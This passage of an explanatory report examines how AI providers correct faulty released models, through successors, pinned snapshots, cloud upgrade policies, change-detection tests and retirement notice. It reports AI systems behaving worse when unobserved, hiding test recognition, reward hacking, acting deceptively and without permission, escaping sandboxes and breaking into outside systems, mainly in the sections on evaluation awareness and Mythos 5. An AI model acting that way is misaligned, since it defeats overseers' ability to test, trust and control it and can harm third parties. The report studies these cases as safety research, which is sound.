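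Replaying real conversations may not remove every clue that a model is being tested. Li and colleagues took conversations with one company's model and had another model rewrite the most recent messages. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, transcripts that had started with Claude still looked more like real use than those that had started with other models. A lab that replays conversations with its own earlier models should have less of this problem.

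Models often say they seem to be in a test, but they can also recognise one without saying so. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK's AISI found that Opus 4.6 identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Researchers can learn more by examining a model's internals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that activations distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models studied.

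Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose made a large one, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also most often stated the wrong purpose for the test.

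Anthropic's Fable 5.2 may be an exception. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of Fable 5.1 and 5.2 on a task designed to tempt models into cheating, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A lab comparing the two versions would have measured an improvement of 46 percentage points with the line and 23 without it. The experiment took a couple of days and the main comparison used a single task, so peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a lab could easily mistake better recognition of tests for better behaviour.

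Some testers have decided they can't correct for a model recognising that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between test results and behaviour in real use. With a staged release, a lab can measure that gap for a new fix while most customers are still on the old version.

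## Leaving the fix to the next model

Any change to a released model can break something its customers rely on, so a lab may decide to leave the model alone. The lab instead finds what in the training data or rewards caused the fault, corrects that, and trains a successor. The fault remains for anyone who keeps using the old model.

### When a successor suits a fault better than a patch

A patch trains a model against behaviour it has already learned, and some of that behaviour may survive in situations the lab doesn't test. A successor trained on corrected data may never learn the behaviour. Leaving the fix to the successor also adds little testing, since the lab has to run its full set of tests on a new model anyway.

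Waiting does the least harm when the fault is mild and the next release is close. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million conversations, in a service that handles 100 million conversations a day. If the successor is eight weeks away, the fault will occur about 5,600 times before then. A patch that removed the fault but spoiled an answer in one of every 10,000 conversations would spoil 560,000 answers. The lab does better to wait if the fault is an odd turn of phrase, but a fault that destroys people's files justifies a patch or a rollback, even if many other answers get slightly worse.

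The lab also has to find the cause before it trains the successor, because repeating the same training will probably reproduce the fault. In 2026 OpenAI started training a successor before it had found the cause of a fault, though the fault was unusually mild.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not look alarming at the time.

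The habit became much stronger with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI looked at where the creatures appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one called Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word was nearly 80 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. The mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities if the models had just picked up an internet fashion.

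The Nerdy system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the pattern. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening it. The company used Codex, its programming tool, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

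OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. As training went on, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though they started from a much lower level without it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt as a stopgap. For users who liked the goblins, the company published a command that removes the instruction.

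### How a new model inherits an old habit

A habit can outlast the reward that caused it because labs reuse their models' answers as training data. If answers with the habit score higher, more of them end up in the supervised fine-tuning data, and the next model learns to write that way more often. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a fraction p of a model's answers have the habit, and the lab is u times as likely to keep such an answer for training as any other. If the next version imitates the kept answers exactly, its fraction p′ is given by:

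p′ / (1 − p′) = u × p / (1 − p)

Each round of reuse multiplies the odds of the habit by u. With u = 1.5, a habit that starts in 1 answer in 1,000 reaches about 5.5% of answers after ten rounds. Removing the reward sets u to 1, which stops the growth but leaves the habit at 5.5%. To reduce it, the lab has to remove examples of the habit or dilute them with other data. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, but OpenAI still had good reason to filter its data as well as remove the reward.

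Even filtering for single words takes some care. OpenAI's search found other verbal tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A filter that deleted every mention of an animal would have removed useful answers about biology.

### Why a trivial fault is useful evidence

Mentions of goblins are easier to study than deception or flattery because software can count them. Graders may disagree about what counts as flattery, and a change in the score may come from the grader rather than the model. A serious fault may also disappear during a test that the model detects, but there is no obvious reason for mentions of goblins to do so. The case is therefore unusually clear evidence that a reward meant for a small share of answers can change the model's other answers.

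The same process could spread a more serious fault. For example, if a reward favoured confident reports of finished work in one kind of task, the model could start making false reports in others. Anthropic has found a comparable effect with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a simplified simulation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight released Claude models tested attacked the simulated site. Anthropic also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in conditions that encouraged reward hacking, and that version attacked the site in 38% of runs.

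Deception might spread less easily than goblins, since labs train their models against deception, while OpenAI had no reason to train against goblins until it noticed them. But deception would be harder to trace, because it can't be identified with a list of words. Even with goblins, OpenAI took about four months to get from the first measurement to the first clue about the cause.

### When the successor is worse

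New training can also introduce faults, as it did in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI cancelled the model in September 2026 because it was deceptive and acted without permission, though Pearl reports that it had also become less lazy. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and getting it to persist through difficulties. Rewarding a model for overcoming obstacles may teach it to work around a broken tool, which is useful, but also to work around a request for permission.

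The cancellation shows the risk of relying on a successor. A lab can't know that the next model will be fit to release, and if it isn't, customers keep the old faults for longer. Customers also had to wait for any improvements in GPT-6.1 Astra, including its greater persistence.

Smaller regressions do reach customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic still released it, presumably because the company judged these regressions small enough to accept or to offset with safeguards.

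### Mythos 5 and later versions

Anthropic's tests before launch missed a way in which Mythos 5 was worse than the models before it. The company later found four incidents, separate from the one at the UK's AISI, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic was most concerned about the incident in which Mythos 5 published harmful software that outside computers then installed.

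To compare models, Anthropic built simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if, for example, the model deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. A second set of tests, in ordinary programming work, measured how often a model tried to escape its sandbox without permission. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

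| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but more often than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. On this measure, most of the improvement was a return toward the level of older models. The sandbox results are more encouraging, because Mythos 5.1 did better than every earlier model.

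The percentages are a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would cause harm in ordinary use, because the AI auditor that ran the exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often customers create similar conditions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Comparing models is more informative than the rates themselves, though Anthropic warns against ranking models with similar scores.

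Anthropic also replayed the original incidents up to the point where each model was about to do harm, then let other models take the next turn. Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% to 85% of the time in each of the three incidents it was tested on. Opus 5 was less consistent, which shows that a successor can be free of a fault in one situation and still have it in another. It always held back in the Mythos 5 incident but almost never did in an incident involving an internal research model.

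#### A version Anthropic didn't release

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one on a few early tasks meant to teach the model to respect limits. In these tasks, a legitimate obstacle prevents the model from succeeding, and the model earns the reward only if it accepts failure. Weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazier, so Anthropic left them out of the other version's training. It also penalised that version for asking unnecessary questions.

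The version without the tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake and no longer thinks they did much to make the model lazy. Anthropic made a trade-off like the one Jain described at OpenAI, but discovered the downside only after release.

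A later experiment supports this explanation. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using a wider set of these tasks. It then scored biased reasoning, the model's tendency to explain away evidence that it should stop, from 1 (best) to 10. The average score was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the retrained version. A lab that has saved such checkpoints may therefore be able to build a better successor without starting again from pre-training.

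Anthropic still didn't find a single root cause. Biased reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because several older models scored worse on it than Mythos 5 but took fewer severely harmful actions. The company suspects reward hacking in flawed training tasks explains most of the differences in the sandbox results, and it has since fixed or removed many of those tasks. It wasn't tracking biased reasoning when it trained Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, yet both scored below 2. Their improvement was at least partly a side effect of other changes, which a lab can't rely on to fix the next fault.

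#### Better training or better recognition of tests

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The two explanations are that training improved and that newer models recognise tests more often. When AISI (2026) reconstructed the July incident, it found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested.

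The results from Anthropic's simulation favour the training explanation. In every run where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did severe harm, its written reasoning described the setting as simulated, so recognising the simulation seems to have made harm more likely. The newer models reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did, and when they did reach it, they were less likely than Mythos 5 to cause harm. However, a model might behave well when it thinks its conduct is being tested, even if it treats a simulated world as permission to attack.

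Calling the setting simulated doesn't excuse the behaviour either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The AISI team found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

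Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before launch, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). AISI had found the fault in July, and its testing could have helped to settle whether the successor still had it.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and reported results from a different test, which used a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. These results can't be compared with the 82% and 33% figures, because they measure different behaviour under different conditions.

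The 5.2 result is also harder to interpret because the model can recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that recognising a test had shaped a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large enough that some of it is probably real, but nobody has shown how much would remain if the model didn't recognise the test.

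Anthropic's improvements are only in the weights of the new model, Mythos 5.1. On September 9, about a week after releasing it, the company still counted Mythos 5 as a current model. The vetted organisations that use Mythos 5 don't have Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, and they get the better behaviour only if they switch to Mythos 5.1.

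## Customers who stay on a fixed version

API customers decide when to move to a newer model, and some stay on the old one until the provider withdraws it. Until then, their products keep any fault that the provider has fixed only in newer models.

### Why businesses pin

Staying on a fixed version lets a business test a model once and rely on the results. For example, a company that uses a model to sort insurance claims might first compare the model's decisions with those of human staff on several thousand old claims. If the model changes, the company has to repeat the comparison. In the forum post *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview*, a Google customer describes a system that uses a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a strict criterion for decisions. The customer said that even minor changes in the model's output would be a serious risk to the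 whole system, and asked how long the preview would be available. Google says that on the Gemini API, a separate Google service, the preview was available for only 18 days after the finished version came out.

Regulated businesses have another reason to pin a model version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators assess compliance at the start and then assume that the API keeps serving the same model. Researchers pin because they can't reproduce an experiment on a model that has changed.

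Developers also tune their prompts and code to one model. Many set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero for more consistent answers. Anthropic's models from the 4.7 generation onward return an error if a request changes the temperature from its default. A customer who moves from Opus 4.6 to a newer Opus may therefore have to change working code, then check whether the answers are still consistent enough.

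Finally, pinning protects customers from unannounced changes, including changes in price, but only if the model name they call always points to the same version. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a customer reports that the model had begun to score audio clips less consistently, although their settings had not changed since April. They could not tell whether Google had replaced the model, and asked for a name that stays fixed. Preview names are not guaranteed to stay fixed. In March 2026, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and pointed its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

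### Upgrade policies on cloud platforms

Many businesses use a lab's models through a cloud company, which may have its own rules for upgrades. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on its Azure platform, where a customer sets up a "deployment" of a model and chooses one of three policies. Microsoft's *Working with models* gives their names and effects:

| Policy | When a new default version appears | When the current version retires |
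|---|---|---|
| `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable` | Azure upgrades the deployment within two weeks | The deployment moves to the current default |
| `OnceCurrentVersionExpired` | Nothing changes | Azure upgrades the deployment to the current default |
| `NoAutoUpgrade` | Nothing changes | The deployment stops working |

Azure customers who don't choose an upgrade policy keep a faulty version for as long as Azure offers it, then move automatically to a new version that their company may not have tested. They can refuse all upgrades, which avoids the untested change but risks an outage. Another policy delivers fixes soonest, but Microsoft recommends it mainly for customers in the early stages of testing, and suggests that those with established applications test a new version before upgrading.

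Microsoft announces a new default version at least two weeks ahead and keeps the previous major version available until its retirement date. A customer who dislikes a corrected version can therefore go back to the faulty one until then.

Some Azure customers who want automatic upgrades don't get them. The upgrades apply only to standard deployments, so customers who reserve computing capacity have to start each migration themselves. On Azure Government, the version for US public agencies, Microsoft skips the automatic upgrade if the new version isn't available for the same region and deployment type, so an agency that chose automatic upgrades could still be left with the faulty version.

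Amazon sells models from many developers through its Bedrock service and never moves customers to a newer model automatically. When a model reaches its end date, requests to it fail until the customer changes the code. Amazon sets its own end dates for most models. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet from its own API in July 2025, but Amazon scheduled the model's removal from five of its cloud regions for November 2026, 16 months later, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, Amazon revised its policy for models launched from September 7, 2026, and at least one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, follows the developer's schedule.

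Google sometimes moves customers to a newer model even when they have named a specific one. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later began sending all Gemini API requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers received any improvements or regressions in the newer model without doing anything.

Google's model names can also make it hard to tell whether a customer has pinned a version. In May 2026, Google Cloud listed `gemini-2.5-flash` as both an auto-updating alias and the stable version that alias pointed to. Google Cloud's retirement dates can differ from those for the Gemini API. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer found that one Google page gave October 20, 2026, while another said that Google had announced no date.

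Large organisations can also keep older models in a chat product. An administrator of ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu can turn on access to legacy models for what OpenAI calls a limited transition period, which lets the organisation's users keep choosing an older model after everyone else has moved to a newer one. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* doesn't make clear which models are included, because it lists GPT-4o as both available and retired.

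### The conflict between stability and repair

Pinning makes it hard to correct a fault in the weights, for a simple reason:

1. Customers who pin a snapshot rely on a promise that its behaviour won't change.
2. A correction to the weights changes the model's behaviour.
3. A provider therefore can't correct a snapshot's weights and keep the promise.

The provider can break the promise, release a corrected snapshot that few customers may adopt, or leave the fault alone.

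The first premise is stronger than what providers promise. Anthropic promises that a snapshot's weights won't change, not that everything the customer sees will stay the same. But customers pin a version because they want consistent answers, and they care about fixed weights mainly as a way to get them.

Fine-tuning a model to correct a faulty behaviour also changes other behaviour. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on programming examples, then had it continue passages from Wikipedia in five languages. A statistical test could distinguish its text from the original model's more than half the time after just one pass through the training data. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning in small open models from the probabilities for one token.

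A detectable change may be too small for a customer to notice. But customers can lose answers they rely on even when average accuracy stays the same. Llama 2 showed this when it got some questions wrong that Llama 1 had answered correctly, which are called negative flips. The provider can't check every customer's product for such losses.

A practical objection to leaving pinned models unchanged is that customers don't pin them to keep their faults. A business that wants stable claim decisions would probably welcome a correction to a model that lies about finishing its work. But some businesses will have already worked around the fault. If a company has told a flattering model to be harsh, and the provider then removes the flattery, the same instruction could make the model needlessly rude. Releasing the correction as a new snapshot lets each business test it and adjust its prompt before switching.

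Providers sometimes change a model under the same name. Nokiapoweruser, a technology site, reports that Google replaced the model behind Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026 because the old one sometimes repeated the same text over and over. Few users would object to that fix, though it is unclear whether it also changed the model behind the API name. But a provider that makes exceptions for obvious improvements also decides what counts as one, and it can misjudge, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

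#### Changing only the wrapper

A provider can also leave the weights alone and add a classifier around the model. This keeps Anthropic's promise, which covers only the weights.

When a provider corrects a model without changing its weights, how stable the model remains for customers depends on what the provider adds. A classifier that blocks a few dangerous answers leaves the others unchanged. An extra system instruction, a soft prompt or a steering vector can change every answer, which can disrupt customers as much as fine-tuning would.

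A classifier with a low average rate of false alarms can still seriously disrupt one business. If it blocks 0.05% of all requests, most customers will never notice, but most of a toxicology company's requests could resemble the forbidden ones. Fable 5's first biology classifier blocked ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results, which would have mattered far more to a medical business than to a law firm.

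Changing the wrapper can therefore resolve the conflict, but only for some faults. It is easiest to defend when the harm is severe, the classifier blocks little else, and the provider tells customers about the change. It does little to prevent flattery or false reports of completed work, which a classifier can't reliably recognise. For those faults, the provider still has to choose between changing the snapshot, releasing a new one and leaving the fault in place.

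### Which remedies reach which users

The table shows who receives each remedy, assuming that the provider runs its classifiers on API requests as well as in its chat product.

| Users | Edit to the chat product's system prompt | Corrected weights (rollback, patch or successor) | Provider's classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Yes | Yes, when the provider switches the model | Yes |
| API alias | No | Yes, when the provider moves the alias | Yes |
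| Pinned snapshot | No | Only when the customer switches | Yes |
| Copy hosted by a cloud company | No | Depends on the cloud company's schedule and the customer's upgrade policy | Only if the cloud service includes them |
| Customer's fine-tuned model | No | Only if the customer fine-tunes a corrected model | Yes, if the provider hosts the model |
| Downloaded open weights | No | Only if the user downloads them | Only if the user runs them |

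#### Fine-tuned models

Some customers fine-tune a lab's model on their own examples, such as past replies to their clients. If the original model's weights are W and this training changes them by C, the customer's model has weights W + C. If the lab later corrects the original model by adding a change F, the corrected model has weights W + F, but the customer's model still has weights W + C.

The lab could add the customer's existing fine-tuning changes to the corrected model, but it trained those changes without the correction, and experiments on merging adapters have shown that separately trained changes can interfere with each other. Fine-tuning the corrected model on the customer's examples and repeating the customer's tests is more reliable. This requires that the customer still has the examples and that the provider still offers fine-tuning.

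OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. From July 2, it also turned away those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

Customers can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI withdraws the base models. But after January 6, a customer who finds a fault won't be able to use the fine-tuning service to correct the model or train a new one. The customer will have to rely on prompts and classifiers, or move to a standard model and lose the customisation. OpenAI has already recommended a standard model, GPT-5.5, to customers whose fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 are scheduled for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

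Once Amazon schedules a model for retirement, customers can keep using versions they have already fine-tuned but can't train new ones. If they discover a fault in those last months, they have to leave it or work around it without changing the weights.

Google is still expanding its fine-tuning service and made it generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. But a newer model may not support everything a customer needs. The customer who asked about retirement dates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was using a fine-tuned version to process large batches of requests, and Google did not support batch processing for fine-tuned models from Gemini 3 onward.

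#### Downloaded weights

Downloading a model's weights is the most secure way to pin a version. Amazon plans to stop hosting Llama 3 8B in March 2027, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them. However, the developer may not know who these people are, so it may be unable to warn them directly about a serious fault.

Many people use open models through a hosting company. The company can install a corrected version for all its customers at once, but it can also change the model for other reasons, such as compressing the weights to save money. Customers may not find out about either kind of change.

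### How long customers stay

Providers publish how long they offer old versions, but this is only a rough guide to how long customers use them. OpenAI offered the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 for more than three years, until October 2026. In September 2025, it announced that it would withdraw several older models, including the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, and said their usage was declining. This suggests that some customers were still using the March snapshot two and a half years after its release.

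Amazon's pricing also suggests that some customers would rather pay more than switch models. The company lets existing users of some older models continue for at least three months at a price set by the model's developer, and warns them to expect an increase.

Complaints about outages show that some businesses depend on models more than a year old. In July 2026, customers calling Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in June 2025, began receiving error messages that the model was no longer available, although Google had given October 16 as its retirement date. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, one customer reported a massive outage and another said their application was completely offline. Two months later, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, partly to keep enough capacity for what it called "ongoing legacy workflows".

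This evidence shows that some customers stay on one version for a long time, but not how common this is. The most useful number would be the share of API requests that still go to a faulty snapshot one, three and six months after the provider releases a corrected one. Providers could calculate this from their own records. Anthropic already lets each customer download its usage by model.

### Checking whether a model has changed

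Customers who stay on a fixed version of a model mostly have to trust that the provider keeps serving that version. Researchers have developed several ways to check this from outside the company.

Gao and colleagues compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a reference model and one from the API. For an open model, the reference can be the published weights. For a closed model, it can be answers that the same API gave earlier. The test counts how many positions in two answers contain the same token, averages this over many pairs and calculates:

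D = (average matches within the reference set) + (average matches within the API set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

If answers from the same set share 12 tokens on average and answers from different sets share 9, then D = 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the two models are the same, D should be close to zero. To check whether a value could be due to chance, the software repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates D each time. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports a difference.

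With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical change, such as compression or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, the researchers used it on 31 endpoints, each one Llama model at one hosting company, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. With a 5% false alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two. Each check cost less than a dollar, but checking a model continuously soon becomes expensive.

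Chauvin and colleagues' method is much cheaper because it requests just one token. Their software sends the letter "x" and records the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the software averages them over many requests and checks whether the averages shift from one period to the next. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

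The researchers used the method to watch 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. None was at OpenAI, where they tracked 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years. The average rate across all providers would have produced about six changes in that time, so this is good evidence that OpenAI kept those models stable during the study. Azure had two suspected changes on four endpoints, one of which served GPT-4o, so a cloud company's copy of a model may change when the lab's own copy doesn't.

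Open models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, although anyone can download their weights and keep them fixed. The test can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. Two companies did not answer the researchers' questions about the changes, and two others declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said that it makes changes regularly.

The method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned. A provider could also recognise the one-letter prompts and answer them from an unchanged model. The test would miss most updates to a classifier, because a classifier would be unlikely to block the letter "x".

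Later methods address some of these gaps. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only the model's text output. It searches for prompts where the two most likely next tokens have nearly equal probability, because a tiny change in the weights then noticeably shifts how often each one appears. The test costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only test.

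A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for open models that detects these partial swaps better than earlier tests. *API-TAIL* (2026) accounts for honest providers also giving different answers because their default system prompts and settings differ. Different defaults tend to shift all the answers together, whereas a partial swap produces a few answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give. Looking for those few answers reduces the risk of accusing an honest provider.

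Unofficial resellers are a greater risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested services that resell access to well-known models. At one, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave measurably different answers from the official models on mathematics and science questions. A business that pins a snapshot through such a reseller may have been using a different model from the start.

All these tests can provide evidence that a model has changed, but passing one doesn't prove that it hasn't, because the provider may have changed something that the test's prompts don't reveal. A cryptographic proof that a given answer came from given weights would be stronger, but Chauvin and colleagues report that one such method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. A much faster alternative exists, but it works only if the provider cooperates.

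## Withdrawing old models

A provider that leaves a pinned snapshot unchanged can still retire it. Every customer using it then has to switch to another model, including those who ignored earlier fixes. Customers need time to adapt their products, so providers announce retirements in advance, and the faulty model keeps answering requests until the retirement date.

### Notice periods

API customers get very different promises from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google Cloud:

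| Provider | Ordinary models | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months' notice | At least 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews; faster if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice | Publishes the earliest possible retirement date while a model is still active |
| Microsoft | Retirement date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | At least 30 days for previews; emergency retirement for security or compliance problems |
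| Google Cloud (May 2026) | Date announced once the next stable version is out | No new access in the last month |

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller versions of both from the API on January 14, 2027. That was three months' notice instead of OpenAI's own minimum of six. A safety concern would have allowed the shorter period, but OpenAI gave no reason, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

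Anthropic now gives customers less notice before it retires a model. They had 189 days for Claude Opus 3 and 114 for Sonnet 3.7, but only 60 to 62 for every retirement announced since December 2025. Customers can plan further ahead by checking a model's earliest possible retirement date, which for recent models is a year after release.

Microsoft tells customers a model's retirement date long in advance but names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before that date, because a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best one available. Customers who reserve computing capacity may have only 30 days to test the replacement in their own region. Microsoft also closes a model to new customers six months before retirement, which keeps a fault from spreading to new products while existing customers prepare to switch models.

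Microsoft says it never extends a model's retirement date, but Google sometimes does. In September 2026, Google Cloud postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image by more than five months, 18 days before it was due.

Customers who use a model through another company may get less warning. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its Copilot programming tool 25 days' notice, although GPT-4.1 stayed in OpenAI's API for months afterwards. Notice periods do not prevent a lab from suspending a model in an emergency, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

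### The costs of waiting and of hurrying

Suppose a fault affects 1 in 100,000 responses and the model receives a million requests a day. Then:

Bad responses = daily requests × fault rate × days of notice

A model that gives 10 bad responses a day would give 600 over a 60-day notice period and 1,800 over 180 days. If traffic falls evenly to zero by the last day as customers leave, those totals halve to 300 and 900. They exclude bad responses given before the provider announces the retirement, and six months spent deciding what to do would add another 1,800.

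Shortening the notice from 180 days to 60 therefore prevents at most 1,200 bad responses, and it may cause other problems. Suppose customers who had no time to test the successor find that their software can't read 1 in 2,000 of its answers, and they take two weeks to fix this. They would get 7,000 unreadable answers in that time. The shorter notice is then worth it only if a bad response does at least about six times as much harm as an unreadable one. A response that encourages a delusion is easily that harmful, but one with an irritating verbal habit isn't.

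### GPT-4o's two retirements

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, without notice. Willison (2025) recorded that as soon as an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared and old GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5. Users protested, and within days Altman restored the model for paying subscribers. He said OpenAI would watch how much people used it and promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal.

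The restored model remained popular, and questions about it overwhelmed all others at a livestreamed event in October. Altman acknowledged there that the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that in early February 2026 a California judge agreed to combine 13 lawsuits against OpenAI. The lawsuits involved ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or had mental breakdowns, and at least one who had killed another person.

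On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced a second withdrawal, giving ChatGPT users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o on February 13. It said that newer models had improved in warmth and creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to The Decoder, the *Wall Street Journal* found another reason, which was that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they struggled to contain the model's potential for harm and would rather move people to safer models.

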